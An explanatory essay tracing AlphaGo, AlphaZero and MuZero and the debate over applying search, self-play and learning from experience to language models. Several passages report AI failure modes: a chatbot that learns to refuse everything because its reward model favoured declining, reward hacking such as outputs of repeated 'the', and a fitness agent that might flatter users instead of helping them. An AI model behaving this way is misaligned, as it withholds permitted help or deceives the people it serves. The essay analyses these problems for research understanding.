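Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaGo Zero had already dropped human games and hand-made Go features, and AlphaZero also dropped AlphaGo Zero's use of symmetry. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change who is winning, so AlphaGo Zero could make eight training examples out of one. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns move only forward.

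AlphaZero estimates the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess games can be drawn. It also uses nearly the same settings for all three games, whereas DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search for Go.

AlphaZero also changed which version of the network played the training games. AlphaGo Zero had tested each new version in 400 games against the current best and adopted it only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped this test and used the latest version. Anthony and colleagues had also trained without such a test in Hex, so the test doesn't seem essential to the method.

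The researchers trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game and then played matches of 100 games with one minute per move:

| Game | Training time | Training games | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 | – | 40 |

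During training, AlphaZero was tested in games with one second per move against two recent computer champions. It overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours and Elmo at shogi in less than two. Training was this fast because DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. The Go result doesn't show that AlphaZero was better than the strongest AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for much longer than the version AlphaZero played.

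Computing has since become much cheaper, and training a strong Go program from scratch takes less of it. Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, told Dwarkesh that KataGo, a 2020 open-source project, cut the computation needed by a factor of 40. He estimates that a few thousand dollars of rented computing is now enough for work that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars.

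AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues attribute this partly to the network, which directs the search towards the most promising moves, and partly to how MCTS combines values. Stockfish assumes that each side will choose its best-scoring move, much as Samuel's checkers program did. If the evaluation greatly overestimates one position, the search picks the move that leads towards it. MCTS averages over many positions, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. The averaging matters especially for neural networks, which can make large errors in unfamiliar positions.

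### MuZero and the results that remained

AlphaZero still relied on an exact simulator, which applied the rules to each move its search considered to determine the next position, the legal replies and whether the game was over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which removed this simulator from the search. MuZero learns its own model of how a game develops and searches inside that model. The model only has to predict the quantities the search uses, which are the value of a position, the promising moves and any rewards along the way, so it doesn't have to reproduce the board.

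| Used in training or search | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | yes | no | no | no |
| Hand-made Go features | yes | no | no | no |
| Symmetries of the Go board | yes | yes | no | no |
| Exact rules inside the search | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Results of real games | yes | yes | yes | yes |

DeepMind never removed real game results from training. MuZero's search uses predicted continuations, but its training games follow the real rules, and their results correct its values. Without those results, the program would have no outside check on its predictions, and the network could go on imitating a search that strongly favored bad moves.

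Even in Go, turning the result into a training signal took some work. Human players usually stop when they agree on who controls which territory, and their scoring rules don't give a clear answer if the boundaries are still open. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with the Tromp–Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any final position, although its matches used Chinese rules. Jang explained to Dwarkesh that Tromp–Taylor scoring can give a player points for stones that any human would consider lost, so the program has to keep playing until it has captured them.

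To save computation, AlphaGo Zero also resigned training games that looked lost. The recorded winner of those games depended on the network's own evaluation, which could be wrong. To measure how often resigning was a mistake, Silver and colleagues disabled it in 10% of games and played them to the end. They set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of the games the program would have resigned were winnable.

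## The case for an AlphaGo-style breakthrough in language models

In 2023, language models answered immediately, token by token, with nothing like the search AlphaGo ran before each move. Several researchers, some of whom had built the game-playing programs, proposed adding such a search. Their statements date from 2023 and 2024, mostly before the release of o1 in September 2024, so they are evidence of what people expected. Later results are needed to judge whether they were right.

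### What people said in 2023 and 2024

In June 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was promoting Gemini, a language model still in training. He told Wired that it was "combining some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the amazing language capabilities" of large models, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4*. Gemini was supposed to use AlphaGo's techniques of reinforcement learning and tree search to improve at planning and problem solving. It was unclear from this whether the model would search during training, while answering a user, or both.

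Noam Brown, who had built superhuman poker programs, joined OpenAI in July 2023. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he recalled that ChatGPT didn't really think before it responded, whereas game programs got much better results when they could think for longer. He arrived wanting to bring that to language models, but he expected it to take a long time. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever thought it might not be so hard, and Brown later conceded the point in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*.

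That November, the OpenAI board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Reuters reported that staff had sent the board a letter warning of a breakthrough on a secret project called Q*. Hetzner (2023) relayed the story the next day in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*. The technical claim was modest. According to the Reuters text carried by NDTV, a model with vast computing resources had solved mathematics problems at the level of grade-school pupils, which made researchers very optimistic. Reuters couldn't verify the claim. The letter is also in doubt, because a source told The Verge that the board never received one, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board’s ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023).

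Outsiders speculated about Q*. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher quoted by Willison (2023), suggested that something like it might enable language models to plan. He pointed out that the models failed badly at fairly simple puzzles that required trying things and backtracking, unless the training data contained something very similar.

The same month, Karpathy (2023) gave a public lecture, *Intro to Large Language Models*, with a chapter that Upcarta lists as "Self-improvement, LLM AlphaGo". He said AlphaGo could improve by itself because winning is an automatic and reliable signal that takes little computation to check. Language in general has no such signal, so he thought self-improvement was possible in narrow fields where a program can check the result, and left the general case open. By 2024 he had become more doubtful about the comparison.

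In *Demis Hassabis*, a 2024 interview with Patel, Hassabis called large language models a necessary but probably insufficient part of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and said DeepMind was working on "AlphaZero-like planning mechanisms on top" of them. These would link lines of reasoning and use search to explore the possibilities. He saw no reason in theory why a system couldn't learn everything from scratch, as AlphaZero did, but thought it would be far quicker to start from what people had already written.

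Two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded a company on the same idea. Antonoglou had been an engineer on AlphaGo, and both had worked on Gemini. In Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*, Laskin called the combination of learning and search the most profound idea in AI and said that language models had only learning. In Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, Antonoglou said he thought Q* was an attempt at expert iteration, the training loop behind AlphaZero. He was inferring this from outside OpenAI, and both founders had a company to promote.

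### Brown's three stages

By June 2025, reasoning models were in wide use, and Brown could lay the two histories side by side. He gave Latent Space the following comparison, which he said many people found tempting:

| Stage | Go programs | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from people | Human games | Pretraining on internet text |
| Computation before acting | Monte Carlo tree search | Long reasoning before the answer |
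| Self-play | Games against itself, from about human level to far beyond it | Missing |

Training on human data produces a strong system but not a superhuman one, and the extra computation improves it considerably. Self-play then took the Go programs to a level where, as Brown put it, people can no longer understand what they are doing. On this view, language models in 2025 were one stage short of the same outcome. Brown himself did not accept this conclusion, because he thinks self-play loses its useful guarantee outside two-player zero-sum games.

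The order of the first two stages matters. Brown argued that a model needs a certain level of ability before longer thinking helps it, and that reasoning on top of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have achieved almost nothing. Laskin made a related point about training: reinforcement learning can't improve a system that never succeeds, but it can start from one that completes 13% of its tasks. A language model depends much more heavily on the human stage than a game-playing system does, because even a random game produces a result, while random text almost never ends in a correct proof.

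The table separates search from self-play, although AlphaZero combined them. The stages in the language-model column also overlap, because OpenAI trained o1 to reason by reinforcement learning. The middle stage therefore already includes learning by trial and error, which is part of "learning from its own experience". The part still missing is a source of increasingly hard practice, which self-play in Go provided automatically because the opponent kept improving.

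Laskin had compared AlphaGo with Gemini using only two stages. He matched AlphaGo's imitation of human players to pretraining and its reinforcement learning to everything after pretraining, and he thought the two recipes were the same at that level. He thought they differed in how much the reinforcement learning could achieve before the model found ways to exploit its reward.

### From imitation to checked answers

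The strongest case begins with the limit on imitation, because training a network only to copy does not push it to surpass what it copies. People publish finished proofs and working programs but seldom write down the dead ends, so, as Antonoglou noted, the internet contains little of the detailed reasoning that a model would need to copy. He also expected developers to run out of high-quality human data.

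This limit is looser for text than for Go. A model that has read the work of chemists, lawyers and programmers can know more than any one of them. Laskin granted that models have this breadth but said they lacked depth, the ability to carry a complex task through many steps. Errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and any error ruins the result, a task of 50 steps succeeds only about 8% of the time. This assumes the system never repairs a mistake. If it caught and corrected four errors out of five, only 1% of steps would fail, and the same task would succeed about 60% of the time. Howard's complaint about backtracking concerned this ability to correct errors.

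The case also rests on the gain from search. AlphaGo Zero was more than 2,000 Elo points stronger with search than without it. Brown recalled that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds over a move and was noticeably worse than top humans if it had to play instantly. He had already learned the value of search from poker. In *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, Brown describes how research groups competed each year by building ever larger poker models. His own program still lost to four professionals in 2015, by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands over 80,000 hands (a big blind is a fixed opening bet). He then turned to planning during play, which his next program used against professionals in 2017.

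According to the notes to Brown's interview with Latent Space, one unit of computation at answer time is worth 1,000 to 10,000 times as much in model size. This is a rough rule, since the ratio varies by task. The economic argument is stronger. Developers were spending rapidly growing sums on training, while a single ChatGPT answer without reasoning cost less than a cent, so they had plenty of room to spend more on each one. Brown thought training alone would become unaffordable before it produced superintelligence.

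Extra thinking only helps if there is a way to tell good results from bad ones. Brown's example is a Sudoku puzzle, which is hard to solve but easy to check, so a solver with enough time will eventually find the answer and recognise it. By contrast, thinking longer doesn't help someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan, because a guess is as hard to check as it was to produce. Brown calls the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it the generator–verifier gap. Like Sudoku puzzles, mathematics problems with known answers and programs with test suites have this gap.

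In an experiment cited in Brown's slides, Minerva, a Google language model, answered 33.6% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark correctly. When the researchers took many solutions to each problem and chose the most common answer, which requires no checker, the score rose to 50.3%, but the gain levelled off before 100 solutions. Voting can only find the model's most common answer, whereas a checker can pick out a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, and training can then make that answer more likely.

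Together these points describe a loop with no obvious reason to stop at human level. Pretraining gives the model a competent start, longer thinking sometimes produces better work than its first attempt, a checker identifies that work, and training teaches the model to produce such work on the first attempt. Laskin said that a ground-truth reward, a signal that measures actual success, more or less guarantees success in reinforcement learning. He based this on games, including StarCraft and Dota 2. The StarCraft result only partly supports him, because DeepMind's program relied heavily on imitating human games, and DeepMind never released a version that learned without them.

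Laskin also said the weakest part of the case is that most tasks have no reliable test, and a trained reward model is prone to reward hacking. He described a chatbot whose reward model has seen only examples in which declining a sensitive question was the right response. The chatbot may learn that declining always earns reward and stop answering anything. Search doesn't help here, because a player who misjudges every position gains nothing by looking ten moves ahead.

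Brown thought critics exaggerated this restriction. His counterexample was Deep Research, an OpenAI product that writes reports, a task with no easy measure of success. He took its heavy use as proof that reasoning models can do well beyond mathematics and code. Its popularity shows that users find the reports worth having, but it is much weaker evidence that they are accurate. It is also little evidence that training could make them better than the best human work, as the comparison with AlphaGo would require.

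### Four claims inside the comparison

In 2026, Dwarkesh still introduced AlphaGo as the cleanest example of search, learning from experience and self-play. Because AlphaGo combined all three, "an AlphaGo for language" can refer to any of four claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

**Search at answer time.** The claim is that a language model gives better answers if it computes for longer before answering. Brown's standard for success was a method that worked across many fields, unlike Monte Carlo tree search, which suits Go but not poker. OpenAI's researchers believed o1 met this standard. Hunter Lightman, who had spent most of his time at the company on mathematics, told Sequoia Capital that a model built during o1's development outscored all their systems built specifically for mathematics. The model also wrote that a step was wrong and went back,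 which he had not expected from a model that predicts one token after another.

This claim has held up best of the four. Brown's slides list thinking times of seconds for o1, minutes for its successor o3, hours for a model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and days or weeks for later systems that run models inside larger programs. He expected cost and waiting time to become the constraints, since evaluating a model that thinks for three weeks takes at least three weeks. But o1, like DeepSeek-R1, writes out a chain of reasoning instead of building a search tree, so its success is stronger evidence for longer thinking than for AlphaGo's kind of search.

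Thinking for a week about one problem can leave a model no better at the next, because its weights haven't changed. Antonoglou proposed using expert iteration to make language models learn from search too, with a reward model or the language model itself in place of the value network. If this worked, he said, developers could "effectively exchange compute for intelligence", as with AlphaZero, where larger networks and more games always produced a stronger player. He acknowledged that the simplest version, training a model on whatever it produces, had made models collapse.

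**Self-generated problems.** Go players create new positions just by playing, but a language model needs a supply of questions. Hassabis was "very optimistic" that systems could generate their own data by interacting or conversing with each other. When Patel asked how this would yield anything beyond what the models had already seen, Hassabis answered that a whole science was still needed. He would judge the approach by whether developers could find the gaps in a model's training data and generate material to fill them. Laskin expected tasks to come mainly from products that people use, so his version of the AlphaGo moment didn't depend on models inventing their own problems.

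People used several standards for superhuman results. One was move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake but turned out to be excellent. An interviewer asked the o1 team whether their model had done anything similar. Lightman remembered it solving a programming problem by a strange method, but he thought it probably hadn't found the normal solution and had kept trying until something worked.

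Antonoglou set a standard of reliability, contrasting AlphaGo Master's unbroken run of online wins with the language-model agents of 2024, which might do something impressive once in two attempts or once in ten. Laskin wanted AlphaGo's depth across the full breadth of a language model, which he called "digital AGI", and he thought it was about three years away, around 2027. A language model that produced a proof no mathematician had found would match move 37 but still meet neither standard.

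## The case for learning from experience instead of human text

In the versions of the AlphaGo comparison that Brown, Hassabis and Laskin give, a model trains on human text before it improves by practice. But David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, thinks AI should learn to do without human data, because AlphaZero used no human games and surpassed AlphaGo, which had started from them. He made this case in the Google DeepMind podcast episode *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025). The abstract of his November 2025 talk, *The Era of Experience*, calls the move away from human data an "inevitable transition".

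AlphaZero trained without human games, but it still had the rules of the game, which produced every position it saw and determined every result. A system trained without human text needs something else to supply its problems and judge its answers.

### Grounded rewards, long streams and world models

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose that an agent should learn by acting in the world and observing the consequences. They argue that imitation can make a system competent but probably not superhuman, and that a replacement for human data has to keep improving as the agent does. An agent would soon learn all it could from a fixed procedure for generating examples. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent improves too.

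The main change Silver and Sutton propose is to the reward. Language models mostly learn from what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an answer is good before anyone has acted on it. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. A grounded reward measures what happens after the agent acts. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a climate agent from carbon dioxide levels. People can still supply a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty, rather than predicting this from the recipe.

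Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years. A chatbot usually works in short episodes and carries little from one to the next, so it can't pursue a goal that takes a year to show results. A long stream may have no final result to learn from, so Silver and Sutton want to bring back learned estimates of value, like the ones Tesauro's backgammon network made between moves.

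The agent would plan with a world model that predicts the consequences of its actions, including the reward. Before recommending a gym, a health assistant would predict how the user's heart rate and sleep would change, and later correct the model using what happened. MuZero learned and planned with such a model in board games. Silver and Sutton think that checking predictions against reality also protects an agent from inheriting human mistakes. An agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People replaced both explanations by running experiments.

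The essay's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion, because both of its recent examples began with human material. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples, but it started as a model pretrained on human text. These systems show that a program can learn a great deal from its own attempts after a human start, as Brown and Laskin expected, but they don't show that it can learn without that start.

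### What Ineffable Intelligence plans to build

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that takes the more radical position. According to The Decoder, he wants it to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Sequoia Capital, one of the company's lead investors, calls the planned system a superlearner in its announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. According to the announcement, the system would discover everything for itself, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, without pretraining or imitation, "in a world built to teach it".

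In April 2026, the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, which Fortune (2026) calls the largest seed round ever in Europe. The investors included Nvidia, Google and Sovereign AI, a UK government fund (Sovereign AI, 2026). Around the same time, Silver compared human data to fossil fuel. The comparison suggests that human data is a limited stock that was useful for getting started, whereas an agent can keep producing experience indefinitely.

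FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* found no paper, demonstration or benchmark from Ineffable as of summer 2026, and the company's main computing cluster had only started running in June. FutureSearch's median forecast for a first public technical result is February 2028, with an 80% range from February 2027 to June 2030. It considers games or simulated environments the most likely subject, at 33%. A result in a game would mostly repeat what AlphaZero showed. Silver has said that language, video and code are "in good hands" elsewhere, so an early comparison with language models in those areas looks unlikely.

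### Sutton and Javed against simulators

Ineffable plans to train its system in simulations, which Silver has not described publicly. Sutton, his co-author, is sceptical of simulations. In 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, which they call the big world hypothesis. An agent's beliefs about the world are therefore approximations that it has to keep updating. Sutton said any simulation is "microscopic" compared with the world, according to The Next Web's report on the podcast.

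A computer that applies the rules of Go produces real games of Go, so AlphaZero trained on the same game it played in matches. A simulated patient, however, leaves out some of what happens to real patients. If the simulation includes the benefits of exercise but not injuries, an agent trained in it will learn to prescribe as much exercise as possible, and more training will reinforce this mistake.

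Sutton also calls it a "big mistake" to rely on synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model or another program generated. He says nobody can synthesise other people's minds, and he objects that someone has to decide which data to generate, which brings back the human judgement that learning from experience was supposed to remove. This second objection also applies to Ineffable, because the people who build a world to teach an agent decide what is in it.

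Oak Lab's alternative is an agent that never stops learning from the real world. Sutton outlined the design in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025). Every part of the system learns continually, and each weight has its own learning rate, which the system also learns, whereas TD-Gammon used a single learning rate, α, for the whole network. One known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones, but Sutton calls this "totally curable". Oak Lab aims to build, within five to ten years, a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts.

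The evidence on synthetic data is mixed. A 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues, cited by The Next Web, found that models get worse when they train repeatedly on their own output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and co-authors found that this happens when synthetic data replaces human data, but not when developers add it to the human data. Microsoft trained its model Phi-4 on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens.

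The Next Web points out that Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and code, because a checker can catch bad examples there. AlphaZero's games were also machine-made data, and they were useful because the rules scored each one correctly. The disagreement between Silver and Sutton therefore matters less for training against a good verifier than for their wider ambitions, where a simulator would have to stand in for people and the physical world.

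### Can a mind start from nothing?

EQT Ventures, another of Ineffable's investors, defends starting from nothing in *On a mission to make first contact with superintelligence* by pointing to evolution. Early life had no intelligence to imitate and only survival as feedback, yet over billions of years evolution produced brains that can do mathematics on about twenty watts.

Karpathy disagrees with the comparison to animals because animals don't learn from nothing. They are born with structure built by evolution. A foal can walk within hours of birth, which leaves almost no time for trial and error. On this view, pretraining gives a model a similar head start. Karpathy describes language models as ghosts distilled from human writing rather than animals shaped by experience, and he considers them a legitimate path to better AI.

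Each argument is right about a different process. Evolution started from nothing, but it needed billions of years and an enormous number of organisms. A single animal learns quickly, but it builds on evolution's results. The twenty-watt figure covers only running the finished brain, not producing it. So the evolution argument shows that starting from nothing is possible, but not that a company can afford it.

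AlphaZero could start from random weights because even random games have a result. A superlearner that begins with motor skills can't earn a reward for a proof before it has learned what a proof is, so its builders would have to arrange easier tasks that lead up to one. Choosing and ordering those tasks takes human knowledge, even if the system never reads human text.

About six months before Silver's remark, Patel used the same fossil-fuel comparison to defend human data in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). Fossil fuels were a necessary step toward renewable energy, and he thinks human data may be a necessary step too, because pretraining gives a model a useful starting point and reinforcement learning on tasks with a true answer takes it further. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Sutton had told him that learning from experience is the method that scales,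 because an agent tries things and sees what works, and "No one has to tell you".

Results in Go favour Silver on one point, because the self-taught network overtook a network of the same design that had learned from human games. The human start gave no lasting advantage. But both methods worked in Go, so researchers could compare them. For general knowledge, only learning from human text has produced a capable system so far, and Ineffable would have to show that learning from experience can do so too.

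### Does a grounded signal behave like a win?

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that games have "singular, precisely defined rewards", while real problems have many rewards that seem ill-defined. They propose a second neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs the reward as a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent maximises this combination from day to day, while the user's reports of how satisfied they are slowly adjust how the network combines the signals.

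This brings human judgement back into the reward. Designers choose what to measure, and users choose the goal and decide whether the agent has met it. Silver and Sutton reply that a small amount of human data can guide a large amount of independent learning. They have a point, because people judge the results instead of the methods, so the agent is free to find a training plan that no coach would have approved. Similarly, AlphaZero surpassed human players at Go even though people invented the rules.

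But nobody had to adjust the rules of Go during training, and AlphaZero couldn't influence them. A fitness agent rewarded for user satisfaction can influence its reward, because it may find that praising users pleases them more reliably than making them fitter. Silver and Sutton expect users to notice such problems and correct the reward, although they concede that this isn't guaranteed to work. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post replying to their essay, objects that misleading feedback can also make an adaptable reward worse.

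The signals themselves differ from a win in how long they take and in how easily they can improve while the real goal doesn't. The following comparison uses examples from the essay, with rough times:

| Signal | Time to a result | How it can improve without the real goal |
|---|---|---|
| A win at Go | Minutes or less in self-play | It can't, because winning is the goal |
| Energy used to cool a data centre | Hours | The servers overheat |
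| Strength of a material in a simulator | Minutes to days | The simulator is wrong about the material |
| Resting heart rate | Weeks | A drug slows the heart |
| Spanish exam results | Months | The student memorises past papers |
| Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere | Years | Industries that people depend on shut down |

Cooling comes closest to a game, because the meter gives quick readings and engineers can add a limit on temperature. The exam is the least "grounded" of these signals, because people write the questions and decide which of the student's answers are right.

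Learning from experience can be slow even when the signal is accurate. Suppose one piece of advice lowers a user's resting heart rate by one beat per minute more than another, and the weekly average varies by about three beats for unrelated reasons. After n weeks on each, the difference between the two averages has a typical error of 3 × √(2/n) beats. The one-beat difference is twice that error when n is 72. The agent would therefore need 144 weeks, almost three years, to compare two pieces of advice on one person, whereas AlphaGo Zero's first run completed about 19 games every second.

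Noise alone doesn't prevent learning. TD-Gammon learned backgammon despite the randomness of the dice because it could play hundreds of thousands of games. A health company could similarly get its answer in one week from 144 users, if they all respond to the advice in much the same way. A climate agent has only one atmosphere to learn from, so adding users wouldn't produce results any sooner.

Silver and Sutton count the slowness of real-world experience as a safety benefit. A new drug has to go through real trials, which take time, and they think such delays may slow down AI that improves itself. The same delays limit how much an agent can learn from grounded rewards. A simulator would remove the delays, but it would also remove the safety benefit, and the reward would measure only what the simulator's builders had thought to include.

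## The case that games are a special kind of problem

Silver and Sutton treat AlphaZero as a guide to how machines should learn in general, but sceptics think it succeeded because of particular features of Go. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, raised this objection early, telling Quanta Magazine (2018) that "games are a very, very unusual thing". He doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would transfer easily to other problems.

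Patel applied the objection to language models in *Will scaling work?*, a December 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast essay written as a debate between an invented sceptic and believer. The sceptic points out that AlphaGo's play could be judged by whether it had won, whereas novel reasoning has no such test. He adds that a tree search through possible thoughts, which runs the model at every node, would take far more computation than a search through Go moves. That would be in addition to the computation needed to scale up the models themselves, which he puts at nine orders of magnitude more than the largest models of the time had used. Reasoning models such as o1 don't build a search tree, so his point about the computation needed for search has held up less well than his point about winning.

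### Go trained on human preferences

Karpathy developed the point about winning in an August 2024 post titled *RLHF is just barely RL*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, was then the usual last stage of training a chatbot. Its reward comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

Karpathy imagined training AlphaGo on human preferences. Labellers would look at two Go boards and pick the one they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model could learn to predict their choices, and the program would learn to reach boards that the reward model scores highly. He gave two reasons why this would fail. The labellers' preferences may be a poor guide to who is winning. Worse, the reward model will give high scores to some bad boards unlike any in its training data, and the program will learn to reach those boards because it is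 trained to get high scores.

Samuel's checkers program had only the first of these problems. Piece advantage was sometimes a poor guide, but the program counted the pieces correctly even in unusual positions. A reward model can be a poor guide and also give wildly wrong scores.

According to Karpathy, a chatbot trained for too long against a reward model may start answering many prompts with "The the the the the the", because the reward model happens to rate this highly. Developers can add such cases to the reward model's training data, but further training then turns up others, so they stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. AlphaGo's training didn't have to stop early, because the reward in Go is "cheap to evaluate and impossible to game".

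Karpathy still thought RLHF was useful, because an average person who would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips can pick the best of several. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* makes the same point about many other goals, which people can easily judge but can't easily write down as an exact reward.

Karpathy also wrote that nobody had convincingly demonstrated real reinforcement learning on a language model at scale in an open domain. OpenAI released o1 a month later, but its success in mathematics and programming doesn't refute him, because those fields have answer keys and tests. His examples of open tasks were summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing software, telling a joke and rewriting Java code in Python. Only the last has an obvious checker, which runs both programs on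 the same inputs and compares the results. Karpathy considered the other tasks difficult but not impossible. He thought a model trained on an actual reward for such work would have a real chance of beating people at it.

Karpathy later became pessimistic about reinforcement learning for language models, though he still wanted models to practise making decisions and see how well those decisions worked. The Decoder reports that the main challenge for this approach is building a large and varied set of environments to practise in.

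### Where the improvement comes from

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, raised an objection that would apply even if nothing could fool the reward model. Gwern asks where the improvement comes from in any system that is supposed to improve itself. It may come from new data or from more computation on the data the system already has.

The rules of Go define the whole game as a tree of every possible position and continuation, so a program that computes more positions is also collecting more data about Go. With enough computation, it can become arbitrarily good.

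Text, by contrast, is mostly about a world outside the text. A model that trains on its own writing gets no new facts about that world. It can only get faster at producing what it could already work out.

Training data can be useful even when it adds no new information, as Gwern illustrates with chess in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (2025). Games played by the chess program Stockfish contain no information that isn't already in the rules, because a simple search with enough computing power could play at least as well. But a language model trained on those games can learn to play fairly good fast chess without any search, because it learns the results of Stockfish's computation and doesn't have to repeat it.

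Information can also come from whoever selects the training examples. If a person picks the best of 1,024 outputs, the choice adds at most 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A checker that accepts or rejects one output adds at most one bit. If it accepts 1% of outputs, each verdict adds about 0.08 bits on average, because the verdict is nearly always the same. If the model picks its own best output, the choice adds no outside information.

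Huang and Block (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse this last case mathematically. They start from the observation that models are often better at verifying answers than at producing correct ones. A model can therefore judge its own outputs, and training can shift probability towards the ones it rates highly, which they call sharpening.

Suppose a model gives a good answer to a question 1% of the time and can recognise it. It has a 63% chance of producing a good answer at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. After training on its best attempts, it may give a good answer the first time. But if it produces one only once in a trillion attempts, it will almost never have one to recognise.

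Huang and Block use the term "coverage" for the requirement that the initial model already be likely enough to produce good answers. They prove that if the model has enough coverage, fine-tuning it on its own selected outputs is optimal in the worst case. Reinforcement learning can do better by exploring during training, in which case it doesn't need the same coverage at the start.

### How large a bounded gain can be

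Gwern's argument implies that self-training has a limit, but the limit may be high. For example, a model could create its own exercises in correcting mistakes. It would insert a plausible mistake into a valid piece of reasoning, then practise finding the mistake and recovering from it. Its corrections would be easy to check against the original reasoning. The method should keep working as long as the model is better at recognising good reasoning than at producing it.

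The believer in Patel's debate relies on the same difference. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, developers can reward that success until the rate rises to 10 in 100 and then 90, before moving on to longer tasks. The sceptic replies that such training brings out abilities the model already has, and that nobody has shown it can add new ones.

Gwern was similarly doubtful at first, because the gains from self-training seemed to run out after two or three rounds. A model trained to produce only the outputs it rates highest eventually can't rank one above another, so it can no longer select better ones to train on.

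By 2025, Gwern was more optimistic. The objection rests on the data processing inequality, a mathematical result that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. Gwern wrote that the inequality "means much less than meets the eye", because no real system has enough computation to learn everything from its data. If a reasoning model tries many answers and finds the right one, developers can train the next model on that attempt, and the next model can start on harder problems. This resembles AlphaZero's training, but it requires a way to tell which attempt was right.

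A computer can check a proof in formal mathematics because the axioms and rules of logic determine whether it is valid, just as the rules of Go determine who won. But finding out whether a new drug helps cancer patients survive requires a trial, no matter how much computation is done on existing text.

For questions like this, Gwern suggested a different kind of self-play. The model would build a large tree of arguments, find the uncertain premise that most affects its conclusions, and query a person about it. It would then be trained on the corrected tree. The model would do most of the reasoning, but the new information would still come from outside it. So Gwern's argument is a much stronger objection to training a model on its own opinions than to training it against a proof checker.

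### Six features of games

Games provide at least six things that help a program learn. For each, the table lists the closest substitutes in three kinds of work and what is likely to go wrong without a good substitute.

| What games supply | Mathematics | Code | Open-ended writing | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct and fixed rule for success | An answer key or a proof checker | A test suite | Human preferences, or a model that imitates them | Training rewards work that only looks right |
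| An exact simulator | The rules of logic, for formal proofs | A computer that runs the program, but not the people who use it | A rough guess at how readers will react | Planning favours steps that work only in the simulation |
| An opponent of matching strength | Problems of suitable difficulty | Programming tasks of suitable difficulty | Another model's answer to beat | Practice is too easy or too hard to teach anything |
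| A limited set of moves | Any token, or any legal step in a formal proof | Any token, within the grammar of the programming language | Any token | Search misses good continuations |
| Positions that can be judged early | An estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer | Tests of finished parts | An opinion of an unfinished draft | One final reward has to cover thousands of tokens |
| No gap between training and use | Problems with known answers, in place of open ones | Tasks with tests, in place of users' requests | Paid raters or a model, in place of readers | Training scores rise while real work doesn't improve |

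Open-ended writing has the weakest substitutes for a game's rules and its test of success. *Self-Play By Analogy* argues that language lacks the evident rules and clear criterion for success that chess has.

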